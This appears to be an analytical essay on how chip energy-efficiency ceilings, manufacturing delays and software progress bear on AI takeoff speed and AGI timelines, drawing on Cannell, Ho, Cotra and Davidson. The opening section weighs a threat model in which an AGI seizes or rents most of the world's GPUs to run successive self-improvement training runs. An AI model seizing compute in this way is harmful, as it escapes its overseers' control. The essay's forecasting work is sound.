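### What an AI could do with existing chips

An AGI could also try to take over existing chips. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell estimates how much this would help. He assumes that each round of self-improvement requires a new training run with ten times the computation of the last. In 2023 the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Together they could do about 10²⁶ FLOP in a day.

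The table shows how long each run would take on all of them. Cannell estimates that training a human-level AGI would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Training for human level | One level above | Two levels above | Three levels above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |

Cannell says an AGI could climb perhaps three levels in a week if human-level training takes only 10²⁴ FLOP, but his figures imply two levels in little more than a day and the third after about 13 days.

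Even this slower progress would require several unlikely conditions to hold at once. The AGI would have to control most of the world's GPUs, but Cannell thinks only about a tenth were available to rent, and renting every flagship GPU would have cost over $20 million a day. It would need a much better design than rival teams had. It would also have to train efficiently on chips scattered around the world; otherwise, Cannell expects each round to take 10 to 100 times longer.

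Larger data centres have since weakened this bound. By Nvidia's figures, a 100-megawatt Rubin site performs 1.6 × 10²⁰ FP16 operations per second, so six such sites match Cannell's estimate for the whole world in 2023. An AI company that owned them could give an AGI that much computation without hacking, and with far less need to spread the training around the world.

Cannell expected hardware growth to loosen the bound, but he argues that it also makes a takeover harder, because people with better AI are harder to outcompete. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is already 5 to 500 times what Cannell thinks human-level training requires. The lack of a sudden takeoff since then fits his view that progress is smooth, but it could also mean that researchers still lack the right algorithms. In that case, a breakthrough could suddenly make very large clusters more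 useful.

### Building more chips

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in a comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that a superintelligence could build "a brain the size of a factory", which wouldn't need more efficient chips. He thought one power plant would supply enough energy for it to overpower humanity, and that the real bottlenecks were algorithms and GPU production.

Cannell replied that a typical power plant produces about 1 gigawatt, enough for roughly a million GPUs. He estimated that a data centre with that many GPUs would have cost over $100 billion in 2023, and that Nvidia would have had to grow about tenfold to supply it. He compared it to a cluster for training a hypothetical GPT-5 and doubted that even 100,000 copies of the resulting model could disempower humanity. He thought energy would hold back a superintelligence, even if it didn't hold back the first AGI.

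Another commenter calculated how much computation it would take to train a factory-sized brain. Under the scaling rule the commenter used, a larger model needs proportionally more data, so training computation rises with the square of the model's size. If a human-level model needs 10²⁸ FLOP, a model 10,000 times larger needs about 10³⁶. The commenter expected that AIs only somewhat smarter than people would replace human labour long before anyone trained such a model.

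The year-long run on the whole world's 2021 energy that Ho and colleagues imagined would fall short of that at the central FP16 ceiling:

**5 × 10²⁰ J × 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J ≈ 1.5 × 10³⁵ FLOP**

The factory-sized brain would therefore need about seven years of the world's energy, even on the best conventional chips. Ho and colleagues expect that going beyond 10³⁵ FLOP will require a radical change such as adiabatic computing. They also warn that cost and the difficulty of linking so many chips could stop a run well before energy does.

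Better chips account for only a small part of the growth in compute from GPT-4 to that bound. With the same energy, H100s at peak speed could already perform 7 × 10³² FLOP, about 35 million times the estimate for GPT-4. Raising their efficiency to the ceiling would multiply that by 207. More energy therefore accounts for 7.5 orders of magnitude of the growth, and better chips for 2.3.

Habryka is therefore right that limited efficiency leaves room for far larger machines. But manufacturers can't multiply their output in a few weeks, which supports Cannell's stronger argument that buying more GPUs was far too slow to give a suddenly improving AI even one order of magnitude more compute.

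The two also discussed a $1,000 bet on operations per dollar, which Habryka considered more important than transistor density. He predicted that operations per dollar would double at least every three years. Cannell said he might accept but wanted to settle the definitions first. Cannell later observed that the H100's price had risen in proportion to its speed, so it offered almost no improvement per dollar over the A100. Greater energy efficiency therefore doesn't necessarily give developers more computation per dollar.

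### Other kinds of hardware

Cannell's ceiling applies only to conventional machines. Commenters on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* suggested several ways around it, including reversible computing, optical links and computers grown from living neurons. One argued that hardware alone could cause a catastrophe if slightly superhuman AIs designed much better machines to run on, and that an AI would need to find only one way around the ceiling.

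There is good reason not to treat the CMOS ceiling as permanent, since Cannell's critics need only one alternative to work. But it would also have to work soon. Vaire's reversible chip cut energy use by about 30 percent in its first test, and the low-voltage switches that Byrnes reviewed were not ready for mass production in 2023. An AI might develop them faster than people have, but it would still have to build and test prototypes and make billions of them work reliably.

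People who expect a sudden takeoff find nanotechnology appealing because it might remove that delay. If tiny machines could copy themselves, an AI wouldn't need to wait for a chip factory. Cannell calls this hope "forlorn". He argues that living cells are already nanomachines that work close to thermodynamic limits, so practical nanotechnology would resemble biology. An AI might use it to grow a million brains in vats, but they would be as slow as ordinary brains and take years to train.

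His reasoning is strongest for machines that work like cells. A design could use as much energy as a cell and still compute much faster, so efficiency alone doesn't rule out useful nanotechnology. The larger obstacle to a sudden takeoff is that nobody has built a general-purpose molecular assembler, so an AI would have to invent one first.

### Why better chips come too late for a hard takeoff

In a comment on *Brain Efficiency*, Byrnes made the simplest objection to a hardware-driven takeoff. He expects that once an algorithm has brain-like abilities, three things might improve it within the days or months of a hard takeoff: better code, more or better training, and more of the chips that already exist. He left out better chips because making them seemed much slower.

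A commenter replied that an AI with nanotechnology could make better chips quickly, perhaps by using a DNA printer to create the first nanomachines in a day. But they accepted that this would take a lot of intelligence, so it probably wouldn't begin when AI first reached human level.

Without nanotechnology, a better chip has to pass through several slow stages, starting with design. Nvidia has released a new generation of AI chips about every two years, with the H100 in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. AI could shorten design more than the other stages, because engineers do most of the work on computers.

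AI has already begun to help improve hardware. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system, in which language models propose and test changes to code, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future Google AI chip. AlphaEvolve also made part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster. Google could use the faster software immediately but had to wait for the next chip to use the improved circuit.

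Manufacturers must also develop new processes for making transistors. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's AI chips, began volume production with its 3-nanometre process in December 2022 and with its 2-nanometre process in late 2025. TSMC advertises that the newer process uses 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed, so three years of work made a circuit at most 1.4 times as efficient. AI can suggest materials and analyse test results, but engineers still have to make wafers (the silicon discs that they cut into chips) and test them. An advanced wafer takes about three months to pass through a factory.

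Making more chips requires new factories. TSMC started building its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024, using a type of process it already ran in Taiwan. Data centres then need power, and in 2025 buyers of large gas turbines faced waits of several years. More efficient chips ease the power shortage, since the same supply runs more computation, but they don't make factories quicker to build.

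Design changes are the quickest of these improvements because existing factories can make the new chips. But in the comparison between the Cannell and Ho estimates for the H100, better design contributed only about a threefold gain. Most of the remaining potential gain came from transistors and wires that use less energy, which require new manufacturing processes.

Even a threefold gain would take time to spread. Suppose the world has a million GPUs and makes 300,000 more each year, roughly Cannell's figures for 2023. If the new chips are three times as fast, a year's output adds as much computing power as 900,000 of the old ones, so the world's total would not quite double in that year.

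Byrnes's point also weakens Cannell's argument from brain efficiency. If no one can make new chips within a few months, a hardware-driven hard takeoff is impossible whether chips could still improve tenfold or a millionfold. Habryka similarly objected that an AI can't change the efficiency of the chips it runs on by rewriting its code. How much chips can still improve matters mainly if takeoff lasts years or if some new technology makes hardware much quicker to build.

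### Better software on the same chips

Software has none of these manufacturing delays. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that AI research could speed itself up without more chips if doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. The same chips could then run twice as many AI researchers, or researchers who are twice as productive, and their work would lead to another doubling.

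The arithmetic shows why the threshold matters. Suppose one doubling of effort produces r doublings in the quality of algorithms. Those gains increase the effort by r doublings, which leads to another r², and so on. The total is:

**doublings of research effort = 1 + r + r² + r³ + …**

If r is 0.5, the total approaches 2 doublings and research effort grows fourfold. If r is 0.8, it approaches 5 doublings and effort grows 32-fold. If r is 1 or more, growth continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of data or of computation for experiments. 80,000 Hours reports that, based on estimates from past research, r could be below 1 but there is a good chance that it is higher.

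Cannell doubts that software can suddenly improve by many orders of magnitude. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he compares AI with video games. Programmers learn to use nearly all of a new console's power within a few years, and after that, better programming can't make a modern game run on an old console. He expects AI researchers to find the best methods for each generation of chips just as quickly.

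The comparison depends on knowing what an efficient AI program looks like. Programmers can estimate how much work a game involves from the number of objects it has to draw on the screen, but nobody knows how little computation general intelligence needs.

Yudkowsky's example of a rapid software gain is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell replies that it used 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than any person could in a lifetime, so it didn't learn more from each game than people do. He adds that Go is simple enough for a small, fast network to master, so most of a large brain's capacity goes unused. This is a fair objection to treating AlphaZero as evidence of efficient learning, but AlphaZero still shows that an AI can overtake people quickly in a field where it can generate its own training data.

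Critics also argue that if the brain's software were near its limit, people would not differ so widely in ability, since their brains use similar amounts of energy. Cannell attributes much of the variation to differences in experience and in the brain itself. He admits that his case about software is "softer and less quantitative" than his case about hardware. He also agrees that, if an AI has no easy route to nanotechnology, the main question about a fast takeoff is how much software can improve. His detailed work on chips and neurons does not settle that question.

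### How far each source of growth could go

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate the room for growth in software, chip technology and chip production. They wrote it for Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, and describe it as a rough note. They measure this growth in effective compute, which counts a tenfold improvement in software as ten times as much computation.

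| Source of growth | Limit | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Best possible training methods | About 13 OOM |
| Chip technology | Conventional chips | About 2 OOM |
| Chip technology | Landauer limit | About 6 OOM |
| Chip production | Solar energy reaching Earth | About 5 OOM |
| Chip production | All the Sun's energy | About 14 OOM |

The software estimate starts from human learning, which takes about 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime. Davidson and colleagues projected in February 2025 that a future GPT-6 would train on 10²⁹ FLOP. If each of its operations were as useful as one of the brain's, it would learn 5 OOM less efficiently than a person. They add 4 to 12 OOM because AI could learn from better data than people do, spend more of its time learning and use better algorithms than evolution found. The total is 9 to 17 OOM, with a midpoint of 13.

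That range covers a factor of 100 million, so its midpoint is a poor guide to how much software will actually improve. The first 5 OOM also depend on how much computation it takes to train AGI. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained on 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a model trained with that much computation could match a person, the first 5 OOM would shrink to 2.7, and the total would fall to between about 7 and 15.

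The estimate for conventional chips is the roughly 200-fold headroom that Ho and colleagues found. For the Landauer limit, Davidson and colleagues assume that one 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits. One joule is then enough for 3 × 10²⁰ erasures, or 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is 6.5 OOM above today's level of about 10¹³ FLOP/J. They round this to 6 OOM and call it the limit for non-reversible computing. But at that efficiency an operation would use only 0.2 eV, less than the signal energy of a single reliable bit, so the 4 OOM beyond the estimate for conventional chips depend on hardware that recovers its signal energy.

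Davidson and colleagues base their estimate for chip production on energy. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, and they suppose that this share could rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 300,000, or 5.5 OOM, which they round to 5. Capturing all the Sun's energy would add another 9 OOM. Habryka had claimed that Earth's surface alone offered 10 to 20 OOM of energy and materials for computing, far more than this calculation allows.

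Davidson and colleagues then add up the limits for three kinds of intelligence explosion. Software improvements alone could provide 13 OOM. Adding better chips raises the total to 19, and adding more chips raises it to 24 using energy on Earth or 33 using all the Sun's energy. If chips never exceed the CMOS ceiling, the last three totals fall by 4 OOM to 15, 20 and 29.

Cannell could accept Davidson and colleagues' figure for conventional chips, since it is close to the upper end of his own. Unlike them, he expects only limited improvement in software. By the estimates in the table, software has more than five times as many orders of magnitude of improvement left as conventional chips, so a low limit for those chips would remove only a small part of the possible growth. These estimates are limits, not forecasts, and Davidson and colleagues say that progress could slow long before it reaches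 them because of diminishing returns or regulation.

### Whether more computation makes AI more capable

Extra computation is useful only if developers can turn it into greater ability. They could train larger models, run more copies or run each copy faster. A commenter under *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argued that size could matter most, because a network three times as large as the human brain might handle more complicated ideas at once and find connections that people miss. The commenter reasoned that one human would be far better at science than a large group of chimpanzees thinking at very high speed, so a larger brain might similarly outperform many human-sized ones.

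Cannell thinks language explains most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, because it lets people learn from earlier generations as well as from their own lives. Larger brains helped language evolve, but he sees no reason to expect another change of that importance from making them larger again. He expects speed to be the greatest advantage of digital minds, and says a smaller, faster model is often a better use of the same energy than a larger, slower one.

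Neither side can settle this by studying brains, because no animal has gone through the next increase in scale. The history of language models provides some evidence that scale helps. Cannell estimates that each GPT model used about 100 times as much training computation as the one before. Raising the H100's efficiency to the central estimate of the CMOS ceiling would provide about 200 times as much computation from the same power supply, slightly more than one GPT generation.

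## How the assumed ceiling changes the dates

Combining an estimate of headroom with a rate of progress gives a date. If AGI needs chips as efficient as the brain, as Cannell assumes, the assumed ceiling affects how much chips improve after reaching that level far more than when they reach it.

### Years to each ceiling

If efficiency keeps doubling at a steady pace until it reaches a ceiling, the time this takes is

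**years = log₂(headroom) × doubling time**

The logarithm gives the number of doublings. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 207-fold headroom over the H100 equals 7.7 doublings, or about 21 years at 2.7 years per doubling. The table counts from 2022, when Nvidia released the H100. It uses the fast and middle doubling times from the measured trends, plus the 3.0 years that Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives for machine-learning GPUs. The dates are calculated from these figures and are not forecasts by any of these researchers.

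| Headroom over the H100 | Doublings | Doubling every 2.0 years | Every 2.7 years | Every 3.0 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| 50-fold | 5.6 | 2033 | 2037 | 2039 |
| 207-fold | 7.7 | 2037 | 2043 | 2045 |
| 1,000-fold | 10.0 | 2042 | 2049 | 2052 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 19.9 | 2062 | 2076 | 2082 |

The top row is Cannell's lowest estimate. A footnote in *Brain Efficiency* describes a GPU at the end of Moore's Law with 3 trillion transistors but only about three times the efficiency of a 2021 model. It would draw an unrealistic 10 kilowatts if all its transistors ran at full speed.

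At 2.7 years per doubling, each extra factor of ten in headroom adds nine years. Ho and colleagues' range of 50-fold to 1,000-fold, a factor of 20, therefore covers only 12 years.

Cannell's timeline of two decades for a millionfold gain in energy efficiency would require a doubling every year. One published trend is that fast, but it measures price instead of energy. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* fits a curve to operations per second per $1,000 and finds a current doubling time of about 0.93 years, which keeps getting shorter. Other recent studies find doubling times of more than two years.

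Four years of the table's period have passed. At 2.7 years per doubling, efficiency should have risen 2.8-fold between 2022 and 2026. If AgentWiki's power figures are right, Nvidia's Rubin is 2.7 to 3.5 times as efficient as the H100 in FP8, which is on trend, but only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient in FP16. Efficiency would then be behind the table's schedule for programs that need 16-bit numbers.

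### When progress slows near the ceiling

Chip improvement will probably slow before chips reach a ceiling. Logistic growth is a simple model of this, in which the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. A chip at a tenth of the ceiling improves at 90 percent of the early rate, and one at half the ceiling improves at 50 percent.

Let K be the ceiling and P the efficiency needed for brain parity, both as multiples of the H100's efficiency. The time to parity is then

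**years = (early doubling time / ln 2) × ln[P(K − 1) / (K − P)]**

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, P is 36. With a ceiling of 50, the expression in square brackets is 36 × 49 / 14, or 126. Its natural logarithm is 4.84, and multiplying by 2.7 / ln 2 gives 18.8 years. The table repeats the calculation for the other ceilings.

| Ceiling over the H100 | Years to parity | Year of parity | Gain left after parity | Year chips reach 90% of the ceiling |
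|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 18.8 | 2041 | 1.4-fold | 2046 |
| 207-fold | 14.7 | 2037 | 5.8-fold | 2051 |
| 1,000-fold | 14.1 | 2036 | 28-fold | 2057 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 14.0 | 2036 | 28,000-fold | 2084 |

Raising the ceiling from 207-fold to a millionfold brings parity forward by less than a year but makes the gain after parity almost 5,000 times larger. The ceiling noticeably changes the parity date only when it is close to the parity level. Compared with unlimited growth, a ceiling ten times the parity level delays parity by about five months, a ceiling twice that level by one doubling time (2.7 years), and a ceiling only 10 percent above that level by about nine years.

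Cannell is therefore right that if the brain is efficient, chips would reach parity with it near the end of Moore's Law, but mainly because Moore's Law would end sooner. With a 50-fold ceiling, chips come within 10 percent of their limit five years after parity. With a 1,000-fold ceiling, parity comes five years earlier and chips keep improving for another two decades.

On Cannell's lowest estimate, conventional GPUs would become only three times more energy-efficient and never match the brain. He thinks the brain uses about 30 times less energy than a GPU for similar work, so GPUs would still be ten times less efficient. *Brain Efficiency* says that closing the gap will probably take neuromorphic hardware, which stores and processes data in the same place, as synapses do. Ho and colleagues exclude such machines from their ceiling. If the threefold estimate is right, we couldn't use the end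 of progress in ordinary GPUs to predict when hardware will match the brain.

The parity dates also depend on how progress slows. On a Gompertz curve, the growth rate is proportional to the number of doublings left before the ceiling, so the slowdown begins much earlier than on a logistic curve. With the same starting rate, ceilings of 50, 207 and 1,000 give parity after about 38, 23 and 20 years on the Gompertz curve, compared with 19, 15 and 14 on the logistic curve. The ceiling matters much more on the Gompertz curve because a low one slows progress from the start.

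The record since 2000 fits a logistic curve better than a Gompertz curve. If the ceiling is 207 times the H100's efficiency, chips were about 16 doublings below it in 2000 and 8 below it in 2022. On a Gompertz curve, the growth rate should have halved between those years. But Ho and colleagues cite a steady doubling time of about 2.7 years over 15 years for GPUs doing 32-bit arithmetic, so lower precision can't explain the lack of a slowdown. Rubin's small gain in FP16 could be an early sign of a slowdown, but Nvidia also chose to devote more of the chip to lower-precision arithmetic.

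### The brain estimate matters more

Changing the estimate of the brain's computation shifts the date of parity much more. The table uses the logistic curve and an early doubling time of 2.7 years. "Never" means conventional chips would reach their ceiling before parity.

| Brain's FLOP per second | Gain needed over the H100 | 50-fold ceiling | 207-fold ceiling | 1,000-fold ceiling | 1,000,000-fold ceiling |
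|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | None | 2018 | 2018 | 2018 | 2018 |
| 10¹⁴ | 3.6-fold | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 10¹⁵ | 36-fold | 2041 | 2037 | 2036 | 2036 |
| 10¹⁶ | 360-fold | Never | Never | 2047 | 2045 |
| 10¹⁷ | 3,600-fold | Never | Never | Never | 2054 |

At the low end of Carlsmith's range, chips passed the brain several years before the H100, so the ceiling has no effect on the date. At the high end, even a 1,000-fold ceiling is too low for conventional chips to match the brain. The ceiling matters far more there than at the central estimate, because it determines whether those chips can match the brain at all.

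All these figures are for FP16. At 8 bits, Rubin needs only a five- to sevenfold gain to match a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, which would take until 2032 to 2034 at the usual pace.

The next table compares the uncertainties by changing one assumption at a time. The other assumptions stay at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a 207-fold ceiling, a doubling time of 2.7 years and logistic growth.

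| What changes | Range | Year of parity | Gain left after parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's computation | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 2018 to never | 580-fold to none |
| Shape of the slowdown | Logistic to Gompertz | 2037 to 2045 | No change |
| Early doubling time | 2 to 3 years | 2033 to 2038 | No change |
| CMOS ceiling | 50-fold to 1,000-fold | 2041 to 2036 | 1.4-fold to 28-fold |

The estimate of the brain's computation is the largest source of uncertainty in both the date and the later gain, because it ranges over a factor of 10,000. The estimate of the CMOS ceiling ranges over a factor of 20, which moves the date by about five years. The range of doubling times also moves the date by about five years.

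Replacing the CMOS ceiling with a purely physical limit would have a much larger effect on the gain after parity. A millionfold ceiling is almost 5,000 times higher than the central CMOS estimate, so the choice of limit matters nearly as much for that gain as the estimate of the brain's computing power. That choice hardly changes the parity date unless the brain performs more than about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

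### The limit on computation per dollar

Because chips need electricity, the energy ceiling also limits how much computation a dollar can buy. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 10 kilowatt-hours, or 36 million joules. At the central FP16 ceiling, this gives

**3.6 × 10⁷ J × 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J ≈ 10²² FLOP**

A dollar could buy more only if electricity became cheaper or chips exceeded the ceiling. Even free chips would not raise the limit.

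Current chips are far from the assumed ceiling because the hardware costs much more than the electricity. Ho and colleagues report that an H100 sold for about $30,000 in August 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. At peak speed, it would perform about 1.6 × 10²³ FP16 operations in that time.

| Costs included | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| H100, hardware only | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
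| H100, electricity only | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| H100, both | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Chip at the CMOS ceiling, electricity only | 10²² |

The limit is about 2,200 times the FLOP per dollar that an H100 buyer gets. A factor of 207 would come from better efficiency, and the remaining factor of 11 from cutting the cost of hardware to nothing. If chips at the ceiling still cost ten times as much as their electricity, a dollar would buy only about 10²¹ FLOP.

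Part of the saving on hardware may come from competition reducing sellers' markups, without better technology. Ho and colleagues say that the cost of the electricity specialised chips use is becoming comparable to the marginal cost of making them. If competition cut the H100's price to $3,000, buyers would get about 5.5 times as much computation per dollar.

Epoch AI found that FLOP per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for machine-learning GPUs and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general. At those rates, a 2,200-fold gain in FLOP per dollar over the H100 at its 2023 price would take until about 2047 or 2051, respectively. At the 0.93-year doubling time, it would take until about 2034.

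Hardware may not become cheap enough for electricity to be the main cost of computing. For machine-learning GPUs, price-performance has improved faster than energy efficiency. If both trends continued, electricity would cost as much as the hardware after about 23 years, roughly when efficiency would reach the 207-fold ceiling. For GPUs in general, the two rates of improvement are much closer, so hardware would still cost over six times as much as electricity when efficiency reached that ceiling.

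Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that progress will stop sooner, between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FP32 operations per second. It fits a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and finds that transistor size and the number of processing cores explain almost all the improvement in speed. The limit comes from assuming that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nanometres and that each core needs a minimum number of transistors.

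The article converts this to between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and a three-year life. The conversion looks wrong, although the result appears to match the energy limit. A GPU that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second completes about 10²² in three years, so the published figure is the total for one GPU and still needs to be divided by the GPU's price. At $1,000, the result is 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar.

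The model also leaves out stacked chips and tensor cores, the matrix-multiplying circuits that do most AI work. An H100's tensor cores reach nearly 10¹⁵ FP16 operations per second. The forecast is therefore evidence that smaller transistors may stop helping by the mid-2030s, but it doesn't set a limit on AI chip performance.

### The hardware cap in Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. According to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, Cotra used six comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation this training would take with 2020 methods. The median estimates range from about 10²⁸ FLOP, based on the computation a human brain does while growing up, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, based on the computation done by all nervous systems in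 evolutionary history.

Three trends then make this computation affordable:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after about six OOM.
- From 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest country's GDP.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, until they reach a limit.

The model gives a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2052.

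In the model, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and can never buy more than 10²⁴. Epoch AI explains that Cotra considered smaller transistors, specialised hardware and economic efficiency when setting this cap. The cap is 100 times the energy limit for FP16. Reaching it would require either free chips and electricity at a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, or hardware that exceeds the CMOS ceiling. At FP4, conventional chips could come within a factor of six of the cap.

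Cotra's cap is therefore too high for conventional 16-bit chips, but correcting it wouldn't change the median date, because in the model a dollar buys only about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP by 2052. The table shows when prices would reach a lower cap.

| Cap, in FLOP per dollar | Where it comes from | Year prices reach it | Effect on the 2052 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Cotra's model | 2078 | None |
| 10²² | 207-fold ceiling, free chips | 2062 | None |
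| 2.5 × 10²¹ | 50-fold ceiling, free chips | 2057 | None |
| 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 3-fold ceiling, free chips | 2046 | About 4 to 6 years later |

The delay in the last row is a rough estimate from Cotra's inputs. By 2052, a dollar would buy 4.7 times less computation than in the original model. Spending would already have reached its cap and would be growing only with the economy, at about 3 percent a year, so better algorithms would have to make up most of the shortfall. The estimate assumes that they keep improving at Cotra's rate.

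A sudden end to hardware progress would matter more if it came earlier. By the same calculation, transformative AI would be delayed by 14 to 20 years if prices stopped falling in 2033, the median date in *Predicting GPU Performance* for the second of its two limits. But the central estimate of the CMOS ceiling is too high to change the forecast a great deal by 2052.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that Cotra assumes hardware will improve too quickly. Cotra chose a doubling time of 2.5 years as a compromise between the faster growth of earlier decades and the three to four years per doubling observed from about 2008 to 2018. The comment argues that the slower pace will probably continue or worsen, and puts the chance that Cotra's hardware milestones are too optimistic at 80 percent. Epoch AI later measured doubling times of 2.1 and 2.5 years, which support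 Cotra's choice.

Slower progress would make the ceiling matter even less for the next few decades. If prices halved every 3.5 years, a dollar would not buy 10²² FLOP until about 2076. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with those of superforecasters, people with strong prediction records, in a tournament on existential risk. Their median forecasts imply that prices halve every 4.1 years, in which case they would reach the limit around 2080.

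The commentary also criticises Cotra for using single values for hardware, spending and algorithms, so uncertainty about them doesn't widen the final forecast. One reader pointed out that including that uncertainty would make both early and late dates more likely.

Another reader thought the cost of factories would limit how far chips improve. The price of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. A TSMC plant that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion, so at those rates a single plant would cost 1 percent of world output by about 2047 and all of it by about 2080. Others replied that each new factory produces more chips, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady, but this helps only while companies can raise the money to build one.

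### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, published by Open Philanthropy, simulates research on chips and software alongside growth in spending, instead of putting hardware on a fixed schedule. It combines the results into effective compute. As AI does more of the research, chips and software both improve faster.

In the median results, FLOP per dollar doubles every 3.1 years when AI is a decade away from being able to perform all tasks, but every 0.3 years in the final year. At the faster rate, chips would go from the H100 to the CMOS ceiling, a 207-fold improvement, in 2.3 years. A ceiling would therefore have little effect on most of the run-up to full automation, but it would soon stop the rapid hardware growth near the end.

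A doubling time of 0.3 years is also barely longer than the three months it takes to make an advanced wafer, so manufacturing delays could slow hardware growth well before it reached the energy ceiling.

Davidson and colleagues later adopted Ho and colleagues' limit of roughly two OOM for conventional chips, far below Cotra's six.

Such a cap would move the takeoff model's date more if AGI arrives later. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says Davidson's model gave a median of 2043. With a 207-fold ceiling and no help from AI, logistic growth would bring chips to about half the ceiling by then, and their progress would have slowed by half. The article also reports that John Crox updated the model's inputs in 2025 and got 2030. By that year, efficiency would have risen only about eightfold from the H100, so even a 50-fold ceiling would hardly matter.

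### Spending and algorithms

The change from 2043 to 2030 came mostly from faster progress in algorithms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives Epoch AI's estimate that effective compute for the largest training runs grows 10.7-fold a year, with physical computation growing 3.6-fold and better algorithms making each operation about three times as useful. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year instead of 200 percent.

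Cotra based that assumption mainly on a study of image classifiers and said she had spent less time on it than on the other parts of the model. According to the article, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. Image classification was an easy task with few improvements left to find, so it was a poor guide to progress in the most advanced AI.

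Chips' energy efficiency improves by 29 percent a year, which accounts for only about 11 percent of the current growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If chips stopped becoming more efficient and nothing replaced the lost gain, effective compute would still grow 8.3-fold a year. A level that was four years away would take about six months longer to reach.

Spending on AI can't keep growing this quickly. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will want to see returns on one generation of AI before paying for a much larger one. Larger projects also take longer to build, which further slows growth.

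As spending slows, better chips will account for more of the growth in effective compute. Suppose spending grows by only 3 percent a year and the price of computation halves every 2.1 years. If algorithms still become three times as efficient each year, cheaper computation provides about a quarter of that growth. If algorithms improve by only 30 percent a year, it provides more than half. The CMOS ceiling could then delay AGI considerably, but only if AGI were still decades away when spending slowed.
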